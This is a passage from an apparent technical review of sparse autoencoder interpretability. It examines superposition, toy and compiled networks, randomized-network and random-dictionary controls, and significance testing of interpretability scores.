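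Results varied widely with the SAE settings. With TopK and no normalization, the English network running on SAE reconstructions still produced valid sentences 92% of the time, averaged over several widths and sparsity levels. Normalizing the inputs and reconstructions reduced this average to 0.4%. With an L1 penalty and no normalization, the average was 0.3%. The network was the same throughout, so a bad result from one SAE is weak evidence about whether the network has sparse features.

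To find latents with effects, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss. Let $g$ be the function from a code to the network's output. For the codes $c$ and $c'$ of two similar tokens and a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the term is the mean squared difference between

$$g(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c') \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda g(c) + (1-\lambda)g(c').$$

Clamping the new adjective latent made nouns more common, as predicted, but sentences soon became ungrammatical. The method found latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. What can follow these words depends only on their part of speech, whereas what can follow a noun also depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The team attributes the method's selectivity to the term, which pushes $g$ towards being linear and so favours features whose effects are close to linear. If someone later found that the latents of such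 an SAE have linear effects, the training objective would be part of the reason.

In a simpler system, untrained networks sometimes scored about as well as trained ones. X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, generated sequences from a process that moves at random between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. He trained small transformers on the sequences, sorted their activations into four clusters, and used the moves between clusters to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. When the symbols made the states easy to identify, the error in these estimates was about the same for untrained transformers (0.120) as for trained ones (0.114). Shuffling the cluster labels raised the error to 0.379, so a researcher who used only that control would have credited training with structure that was already available from the input. When the states were harder to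 identify, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221.

An SAE did not improve the estimates. This is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the SAE was trained on only about 19,000 activations and representing four states in 64 dimensions requires little or no superposition.

### Compiled programs

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights. The experimenter knows each variable in the program and where the network stores it, so compiled networks look ideal for counting false positives.

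These networks may also offer a case where overcompleteness is false. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure superposition, describes an experiment that squeezed compiled and ordinary trained networks into fewer dimensions. The networks' task was to reverse or sort short lists. Both kinds settled at about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting, although the compiler had used 45 dimensions for reversal. Once the number of dimensions fell to the number of features, further squeezing made the networks lose features rather than store them in overlapping directions, and eventually fail at the task. The failure is the more useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts features. The toy models of 2022 suggest that superposition helps only when features are rarely active, and a sorting program probably needs most of its variables on every input.

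A direct test would be to train a wide SAE on such a network and count the latents the SAE uses. If the SAE returned 100 easily described latents for a network with 10 features, a large dictionary from a language model would be poor evidence that the model has many features. The example of three atoms for two features suggests that an SAE could well return more latents than the network has features.

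Existing experiments were designed to answer other questions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) applied SAEs with 200 latents to four compiled networks, including ones for reversal and sorting. It used the number of distinct codes to identify which parts of the attention heads contribute to the computation, and compared the result with the compiled program. This tests whether SAE codes help locate a computation, which they could do without matching the program's variables. *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, excluded SAEs because the networks have so few true features that it would be difficult to draw meaningful conclusions. That is a good reason not to use these networks to measure recovery, but a short and complete list of features is an advantage when counting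 false alarms.

### A code based on size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues looked for a counterexample to the strong form of the linearity claim. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single hidden vector as memory. Even the smallest network, with 48 dimensions, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

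The team tried to change one token in memory by editing the hidden vector. One method assumed that each position in the sequence has its own perpendicular subspace, and another assumed the same for each pair of neighbouring tokens. A third assumed that a token's vector has nearly the same direction wherever the token occurs but is smaller at later positions. They call this an onion representation because the network reads the token with the largest vector, removes it and then reads the next.

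| Dimensions | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

*(Share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence.)*

The onion edits also worked on the large networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so the success of these edits alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks also includes the failure of the other edits and the probe results. At 64 dimensions, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed each token before decoding the next succeeded.

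Csordás and colleagues relied on edits and probes, but a simplified version of the code shows what an SAE could return. Let each position have half the size of the one before, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the directions for tokens $a$ and $b$. The sequence $a, b, a$ then gives

$$h = e_a + \tfrac12 e_b + \tfrac14 e_a = 1.25\,e_a + 0.5\,e_b .$$

If the 30 token directions are perpendicular, which is possible in 48 dimensions, an SAE with those 30 atoms reconstructs every hidden vector exactly with at most nine active latents. Each latent has an obvious description, such as "the sequence contains $a$", but no latent stands for "the second token is $b$". The exact activation strengths carry that information. For example, a strength of 1.25 is $1+\tfrac14$, so $a$ is in positions one and three. The SAE would score perfectly on reconstruction and well on sparsity and interpretability, but its latent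 descriptions would not show that the network stores token order in these strengths.

The real code is closer to superposition than this. Entries of the hidden vector can shrink at different rates, so the same token has a somewhat different direction in each position. An onion edit adds a fixed vector that depends only on the old token, the new token and the position. The edits therefore treat the memory as a sum of at most nine vectors from a fixed set of up to $30 \times 9 = 270$, in 48 or 64 dimensions. Activations have this form under the superposition hypothesis. The subspace edits can't rule out superposition, because they required perpendicular subspaces and superposed features overlap.

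The onion networks are a counterexample to the claim that each feature has a direction from which it can be read separately, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that features add up as vectors. A wide SAE that found all 270 vectors would have described how the network stores the sequence, but the network would still need to read the sequence by removing one token at a time.

### From small networks to language models

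*InterpBench* argues for testing on small networks because a method that can't find the right answer there won't be faithful in a state-of-the-art model. This assumes that small networks are easier. They may be harder for SAEs, which rely on features being sparse. A network with ten features that are active most of the time violates that condition, while a language model might satisfy it. A failure to recover features from a sorting network is therefore limited evidence about language models.

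Findings of false alarms generalize better, because one clear case would show that a large dictionary does not necessarily mean many features. The frequency of false alarms depends on the task and the settings, so it does not generalize. Even within one chess network with random weights, the reconstruction score ranged from 0.00 for being in check to 0.95 for having a queen.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tries to combine known structure with a realistic task by using a language model whose neurons provide reference vectors for the MLP layers, the layers that process each position separately. The paper uses these vectors to compare SAEs with transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's computation through sparse latents instead of rebuilding its activations. Because the model is sparse, it can't be used to test what an SAE does when sparsity is absent. But people did not have to guess the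 reference vectors, so a latent that matches none of them is much better evidence of a false alarm than an unexplained latent in a chess network.

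## Untrained and randomized networks as controls

Replacing a language model's weights with random numbers produces a control that has learned nothing. The experimenter feeds it ordinary text, trains an SAE on the resulting activations and computes the usual scores. If the scores are as high as the trained model's, they are no evidence that training produced the structure the SAE finds. The control provides an estimate of $q$, the probability of a pass if the claim that a model learned its features is false.

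This control predates the use of SAEs on language models. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output, can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomized. SAE scores for piece positions were much lower when the chess and Othello networks had random weights. Results for language models are less clear.

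### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Researchers at Anthropic tried the control in 2023 on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They then compared the latents from the original and shuffled models in three ways.

| Measure | Trained model | Shuffled model |
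| --- | --- | --- |
| A person rates how interpretable each latent is | Higher | Lower |
| A language model predicts where the latent is active | Lower median | Higher median |
| A language model predicts which next tokens the latent promotes | Median accuracy 0.74 | 0.50, which is chance |

The shuffled model scored higher on the second measure, which is closest to what later papers call an auto-interpretability score. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", even when only weakly active. A language model can predict such a latent's activity almost perfectly from the description "active on this token". Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as well as ordinary polysemantic neurons. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

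The third measure separates the models most clearly, but the shuffled model could hardly do well on it, because its output weights are scrambled and its latents can't promote any sensible set of tokens. The important comparison is between 0.74 and chance. The SAE's training didn't use the trained model's output weights, so nothing guaranteed that a latent for Hebrew text, for example, would also make Hebrew characters more likely. That agreement is evidence that the latents have a functional role, at least in a model with one layer.

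### Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made a much larger comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used five sizes of Pythia model and several versions of each. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

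| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Initial checkpoint | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

For the two re-randomized versions, Heap and colleagues drew each weight from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the corresponding trained matrix. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per residual-stream dimension and 32 active on each input. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write a description of each one, then to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. The score is the probability that a correctly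 marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5.

The trained and randomized models scored similarly, while the noise control, which the team had expected to perform at chance, scored far lower. The pattern held across model sizes, with a second way of scoring descriptions, and when the team trained some SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. In the largest model, the trained version's scores seemed to get worse in the later layers. Explained variance was also much more similar between the trained and randomized models than between either and the noise control.

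Scores rose with model size, except in the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The sizes of the SAEs are consistent with this explanation. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, and its SAEs had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, and its SAEs had 262,144 latents, or about five per token.

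The auto-interpretability score was also a poor guide to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at once reconstructed activations much worse than the standard ones did, yet their latents scored about as well. (The score isn't completely insensitive, since SAEs trained on just a million tokens scored much lower in later layers.)

Heap and colleagues could not use the usual test to extend the comparison to functional role. That test replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. A randomized model's predictions are already very poor, so the test is uninformative there.

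### Simple latents with impressive descriptions

Examples in the paper show how a random network can seem to have concepts. One latent from a randomized Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "tasks", and its description mentioned responsibilities and jobs to be accomplished, often in a professional or organizational context. Another was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, and its description referred to people or entities with authority over something. The nine latents the paper shows from randomized models each respond to a single token in their strongest examples, but the descriptions alone would give a reader a very different impression.

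To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages in which a latent is most active and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

The entropy of a latent's token distribution is zero if the latent responds to a single token and $\log 8$ if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their later layers did not produce more complex latents.

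High entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy, with latents active on many tokens for no describable reason. Entropy is more useful when combined with the auto-interpretability score, as the revised paper does for Pythia-6.9B. In randomized models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. This is the study's clearest sign of learned structure, but it comes from a plot of 100 latents per SAE, and Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary.

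One reader replied to the paper in a forum discussion that single-token latents probably explain the similar scores, and that SAE researchers had known about them since 2023. This explanation agrees with the entropy results. The reader also pointed to a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, and claimed that no SAE trained on a random transformer would find one. Searching the random networks for such latents would be a good test of this claim, but the reader did not report doing so. The revised paper claims only that high average scores are insufficient proof of learned computation. It does not deny that SAEs capture more from trained models than from random ones.

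An earlier informal experiment on Pythia-70M found less interpretable latents in a randomized model than Heap and colleagues did. Most were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, according to a forum comment by one of the experimenters. The settings may explain part of the difference. Heap and colleagues' smallest SAEs had 32 of 32,768 latents active at a time, so the average latent was active on about 0.1% of tokens and few could have been active on 10%. In the informal experiment, keeping the trained embeddings produced latents for small groups of related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making", which suggests that some of the meaning in a latent can come from the embeddings alone.

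### Why random weights leave something to find

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that text already has sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of feature strengths, mostly zero, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

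$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The same few features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed, from $f_j$ to $Wf_j$. If $W$ is a random Gaussian matrix, nearly perpendicular directions stay nearly perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically changes by only about 0.04.

A transformer's input fits this description almost trivially. Let $z$ have one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere, and let $D$ be the embedding table. Then $Dz$ is the current token's embedding. In Pythia-70M, about 50,000 directions share 512 dimensions, and exactly one is active at a time. The best dictionary for these vectors has one atom per token and an L0 of 1. This is again the dictionary of data points, except that each data point now has a simple description. Later layers add their outputs to the residual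 stream without erasing what is already there, so information about the token can persist through many random layers.

The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed these through a random two-layer network with a ReLU and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. They repeated this with Gaussian inputs that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features.

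Before the random network, the SAEs needed much less activity to reach a given explained variance on the sparse data than on the Gaussian data. After it, the difference was much smaller, because the network's outputs were fairly easy to describe sparsely whether the input was sparse or Gaussian. Real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. If this also happens inside transformers, low reconstruction error at low L0 may partly reflect the architecture. However, the synthetic tests showed that explained variance at a given sparsity is only a proxy for superposition.

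The noise control provides some evidence against a simple version of the second explanation. If layers made any input easier to describe sparsely, the SAEs should have reconstructed the control's activations better in later layers, but their errors tended to grow. However, the noise control uses trained weights, and random layers might behave differently. Testing SAEs on a transformer with random weights and fresh noise for every token would separate the explanations. If an SAE reconstructed this network's activations as well as those of a random network given text, the architecture would be responsible.

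### Structure that is present but not learned

Latents from a random network may not be false alarms. The calculation with token embeddings suggests that the network's activations may really be sparse sums of more directions than there are dimensions. If so, an SAE that decomposes them this way is correct. Randomizing the weights then removes learning but leaves superposition in place, so a high score on the random network is not evidence that the SAE would find superposition where there is none.

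*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) describes earlier work in which linear combinations of features from an untrained one-layer image network performed comparably to fully trained networks. It also reports that a transformer can succeed at many tasks when only its embeddings are trained and its other weights stay random. A property can therefore be available in a network, and even useful for a task, even if no layer learned to represent it.

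The random-network control therefore matters more for some of the five component claims than for others. Token embeddings alone can give a model more directions than dimensions, which can be shown by counting them. Most people who study superposition are more interested in whether training packs many useful features into the later layers. Single-token latents are weak evidence for that claim, even in a trained model, because they also appear in networks with random weights.

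A participant in a forum discussion reported that dictionaries from two runs on the same trained model had an average best-match cosine above 0.95, while dictionaries from a trained and a randomized model scored below 0.3 (a figure quoted from memory). The low score doesn't show that the two models have different features, because new weights change the directions even if the features stay the same, since $f_j$ becomes $Wf_j$. Both dictionaries could have a latent for "papers", with the two latents pointing in unrelated directions. Comparing when latents are active on the same text would avoid this problem.

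### The data's structure and the network's variables

A trained model could also pass this control without using the features its SAE reports. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that people often overlook an assumption when they write a layer's activations as a sum over all its features. The activations need not be that sum, even if the model has many sparsely active features with their own directions. Its counterexample is a language model with a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a subspace of only fifty dimensions.

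In a related thought experiment from a forum discussion, a model draws animals on request. Its first layers compute fifty quantities from the request, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers use only those quantities to produce the drawing. If the training requests cover a thousand animals, an SAE with a thousand latents could give each animal its own latent and reconstruct the activations perfectly with an L0 of 1. A researcher might conclude that the model stores a thousand features in fifty dimensions, even though the later layers use fifty variables and no superposition.

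A control with random weights would not reveal this mistake. A randomized model would not compute size and furriness, so it might well lack the neat clusters for giraffes and elephants. The trained model would then beat the control even though the animals are not the variables it uses to draw. An intervention would help. If someone set the fifty quantities to values that suit a unicorn, the model should draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. A dictionary with one atom per known animal gives no reason to expect this.

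In the same discussion, another participant doubted that the example applies to language models. A language model handles a huge range of tasks, and any one passage involves only a few. Its variables for Latin grammar may all be active together in a Latin sentence, but they are irrelevant to a computer program and so are rarely active overall. The dictionary is also too small to give every combination within every task its own latent, which favours latents for the underlying variables. The argument for sparsity is plausible, but SAEs have become very wide, which leaves more room for latents that represent combinations.

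### A significance test against random networks

In most comparisons with randomized networks, researchers look at two sets of scores and judge whether they are close. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for the many comparisons they made.

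The proposed test has four steps.

1. Choose a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Make $B$ randomized networks.
3. Apply the same method to each of them and compute the same score.
4. Count how many of the randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

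If training makes no difference to the score, the trained network is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the $B$ randomized networks. Its chance of coming first is $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest possible p-value. With 19 randomized networks, that minimum is 0.05, and if two of them match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 0.15. With only one randomized network, the p-value can't be below 0.5, however large the difference in scores.

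*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, using 100 randomized networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews performed far better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they were not distinguishable from probes on randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on randomized copies only in the middle layers. Individual words reveal a lot about whether a review is positive, and random layers pass that information on, so the sentiment result doesn't mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

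A third experiment kept the embeddings fixed and compared trained with randomized layers in Pythia-160M. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The trained layers improved on this slightly, while the randomized layers reduced it to about 38% by the end. The final difference between the trained and randomized networks was far larger than the variation among the randomized ones. If the trained model had been compared only with guessing, its last layer would have been credited with location information that was mostly in the embeddings.

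These experiments did not include running the test on SAEs, and running it on them would take a lot of compute. A probe is quick to train, but each randomized network needs a new set of SAEs, one for each layer. For a model with 12 layers, 19 randomized networks require 228 extra SAEs. Testing each layer separately and correcting for 12 comparisons requires at least 239 randomized networks, because the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.004. Choosing one overall score in advance, such as the average across layers, would take much less compute.

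The paper claims that no artefacts of this kind can remain if the null networks are fully random. This is slightly too strong, because a test at the 5% level still lets through up to 5% of them. The test also can't correct for a poorly chosen score. On the Anthropic team's second measure, the shuffled model had the higher median, so the trained model would fail, even though a person found the trained model's latents more interpretable. A better score would be the share of latents that are active on many tokens and match their descriptions. Heap and colleagues have already looked at this for Pythia, so a fair test would need a different model.

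### Which null network suits which claim

A randomized network removes some things and keeps others, so a result means little until one knows what the control kept.

| Null | What it keeps | Claim it can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights random, same mean and variance | Architecture, scale of the weights, identity of each token | Training produced the result |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything the embeddings learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
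| Initial checkpoint | The real starting point | Something about training changed the result |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model learned early | Later training produced the result |
| New noise for every token | All trained weights in the layers | The result depends on the text |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular axes, such as neurons |
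| Shuffled labels | The activations themselves | A probe has found the labelled property |

Training changes the overall size of the weights as well as their arrangement, so a gap between a trained model and an initial checkpoint used as a control could be due to scale. Using random weights matched in size to the trained ones rules out that explanation. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomized networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the initial checkpoints did, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models. They suspect that the size of the weights is the reason.

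Rotating every activation takes little compute because it doesn't require another network, but it is a useless control for most SAE scores. Applying the same rotation to the SAE's encoder and atoms leaves the latents, reconstruction error and L0 exactly the same. A trained model could therefore never beat this null on those scores, even if every part of the superposition hypothesis were true.

None of the nulls in the table removes sparse linear structure while keeping everything else. Gaussian data with the same mean and correlations between entries as the real activations would be a better comparison for testing linearity and sparsity. Heap and colleagues made a similar comparison for word vectors, matching the mean and variance. The word vectors were easier to describe sparsely than the Gaussian data, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data with planted features were. Unless the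 Gaussian data share the word vectors' correlations between entries, some of the word vectors' margin may come from those correlations, which concentrate the variance in fewer directions.

All these controls change the network or its activations and then train the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues also compared SAEs with baselines in which parts of the dictionary are random.

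## Dictionaries with random components as controls

In the second half of their 2026 paper, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. If a high score shows that an SAE has found the model's features, an SAE with random atoms should score much worse.

### Three handicapped dictionaries

| Baseline | What stays random | What learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
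| Frozen decoder | The atoms | The whole encoder |
| Frozen encoder | The directions that the latents respond to | The activation thresholds and the atoms |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | The whole encoder, and the atoms within that limit |

The team trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The target L0 ranged from 80 to 320.

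They drew the random directions either uniformly or from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which puts more of them where the activations vary most. Their main results use the version that worked better for each baseline, Gaussian for the frozen decoder and uniform for the other two.

These baselines are only partly random. For Gemma, the encoder and decoder matrices have about 170 million weights each, so even the frozen-decoder baseline fits about 170 million encoder weights to real activations.

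### Results on real activations

The scores below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at L0 = 160. The explained variance row is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other rows are averages over three BatchTopK runs.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
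| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The causal-editing score comes from RAVEL. The experimenter sets some latents for "Paris" to the values they have for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

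To measure auto-interpretability, the team used GPT-4o-mini on 200 latents from each SAE, testing each latent on 100 passages. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. At L0 = 160, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version averaged 0.88. The soft-frozen and frozen-encoder dictionaries both contained latents with sensible descriptions, such as words for people's kindness and other good traits. But with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

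At other sparsity levels, some of the controls matched or beat the fully trained SAE. At L0 = 225, the BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder equalled the fully trained one on one-latent probing, at 0.70, while the version with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. At L0 = 320, the soft-frozen version reached 0.78 on causal editing, while the fully trained SAE stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline matched them on both tasks. The 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 came from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing.

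How small a gap looks also depends on the scale. In five-latent probing, the best baseline at each site fell short by 3.0% to 7.9% of the trained SAE's accuracy. But guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the shortfall is 7% to 18% of the trained SAE's accuracy above that level. The JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder left 42% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the fully trained one.

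Across all three sites, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. One-latent probing is also noisy. Chanin estimated that two single evaluations on a Gemma SAE must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. With five latents, the threshold is 0.012 and the gap is about 0.05.

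Causal editing is informative at only one of the three sites, Gemma's layer 12. Shi and colleagues focus on that layer because at Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact but never changes the intended one. In one Llama run, a baseline that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485. The trained SAEs scored only slightly higher, so a baseline could come close to them without editing effectively.

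The same problem appears when researchers vary the amount of training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.708 on one-latent probing, while SAEs trained on 500 million scored between 0.684 and 0.729. All of them scored close to 0.49 on RAVEL. Their auto-interpretability scores did differ, with 0.69 for the SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 0.74 to 0.82 for the others.

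### How far a soft-frozen atom can move

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, but it is also the least random of the three baselines. An atom at the limit has the form

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is its random starting direction and $u$ is a direction of length one perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely. If the model has a feature direction $f$ that is perpendicular to $r$, training can set $u=f$, which gives the atom a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the best of 73,728 random atoms has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. So a soft-frozen atom can be far closer to a feature than chance would put it.

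Korznikov and colleagues show that the probability that any atom could match a given direction exactly is less than $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the dictionary is very unlikely to align with meaningful features beyond chance. The bound is correct for exact alignment, but partial alignment is enough for an atom to be useful in an edit or a reconstruction.

Several atoms can also share a target. Suppose four soft-frozen atoms each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature, and their random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other. When the atoms are summed, the random parts add up more slowly than the shared part, so the sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature, which is above the usual threshold for recovery. The constraint allows such groups, though training may not find them.

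The table combines the results for stricter limits with those for the frozen decoder that has uniformly random atoms. All rows use BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma with L0 = 160.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
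| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues find that probing and editing scores are largely stable across the limits from 0.80 to 0.95. But going from fully frozen atoms to atoms with a learned component of just 0.31 raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68 and explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69. The learned component therefore seems to matter a lot for both measures, even when it is small. One-latent probing shows no such trend.

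The soft-frozen baseline's cosine limit of 0.8 came from observing ordinary training. After 10% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and its atoms still had cosines of around 0.8 with their initial directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may reduce most of their error by making very small adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones. But an atom with a cosine of 0.8 has turned by 37 degrees, so the soft-frozen baseline may be better understood as an SAE that stopped training early than as a random one.

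### The encoder can do the work

In the frozen-decoder baseline, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active. Sparse probing and auto-interpretability depend only on that activity, which is why Chanin could shuffle an SAE's atoms without changing either score. High scores with a frozen decoder are therefore not very surprising, but they were not guaranteed, because the encoder had to learn to work with random atoms and could have learned latents that respond to nothing recognizable.

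Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of these two measures, and it widens the gaps. Five-latent probing drops from 0.85 to 0.73, and most latents score below 0.7 on auto-interpretability. For causal editing, which adds atoms back into the model's activations, the stricter test is to freeze the decoder, and the score falls from 0.72 to 0.55. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from Makelov and colleagues, who found that dictionaries with a frozen decoder were much worse than trained dictionaries at controlling a model on sentences like the earlier example about Alice and Bob.

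Chanin ran the closest thing to an independent check, using an SAE with a random encoder and a random decoder. He tuned only a single activation threshold, to match the random SAE's L0 to that of a public SAE with 16,384 latents for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Fully random SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
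| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.291 |

All three measures can distinguish a trained dictionary from one that has learned nothing. (An edit can score below 0.5 by damaging the facts it should preserve.) The random SAE's probing score is close to the 0.73 that Korznikov and colleagues found with a frozen encoder, as expected if probing ignores the decoder. The score is also uncomfortably high, because a dictionary that learned nothing keeps about two-thirds of the trained SAE's accuracy above 0.5.

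### Chance matches in a large dictionary

A large random dictionary does not reconstruct activations by containing the right directions, since its best match to any given feature has a cosine of only about 0.09. It does so by combining many poor matches. Take a random vector in 2,304 dimensions and keep the 160 atoms, out of 73,728, that point most nearly towards it. Their cosines with the vector average about 0.07. Weight each atom by its cosine, add them up and rescale the total. If $S$ is the sum of the squared cosines, the result captures a share of about

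$$\frac{S}{1+S}$$

of the vector's squared length. Here $S$ is about 0.69, so the share is 41%, even though the vector is pure noise. The BatchTopK SAE with uniformly random, frozen atoms explained 43% of the variance of real activations. The close agreement is partly luck, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but it shows that an explained variance of this size does not require any match with the model's features.

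With only 2,304 atoms, the same procedure captures about 21% of the variance. Widening a random dictionary can therefore double the variance it explains at a fixed L0 even when there are no features to find, so better reconstruction from a wider dictionary is not by itself evidence for overcompleteness.

Probing benefits from chance in another way, because the experimenter picks the latents that best separate the two classes. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably match a concept by accident. A simple model indicates how much this could help. Suppose activations in each class have a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and the squared distance between the class averages is a tenth of the total variance within a class. If a random direction is $z$ standard deviations better aligned than average with the difference between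 the classes, a classifier that uses only that direction has an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sqrt{0.1}}{2}\right),$$

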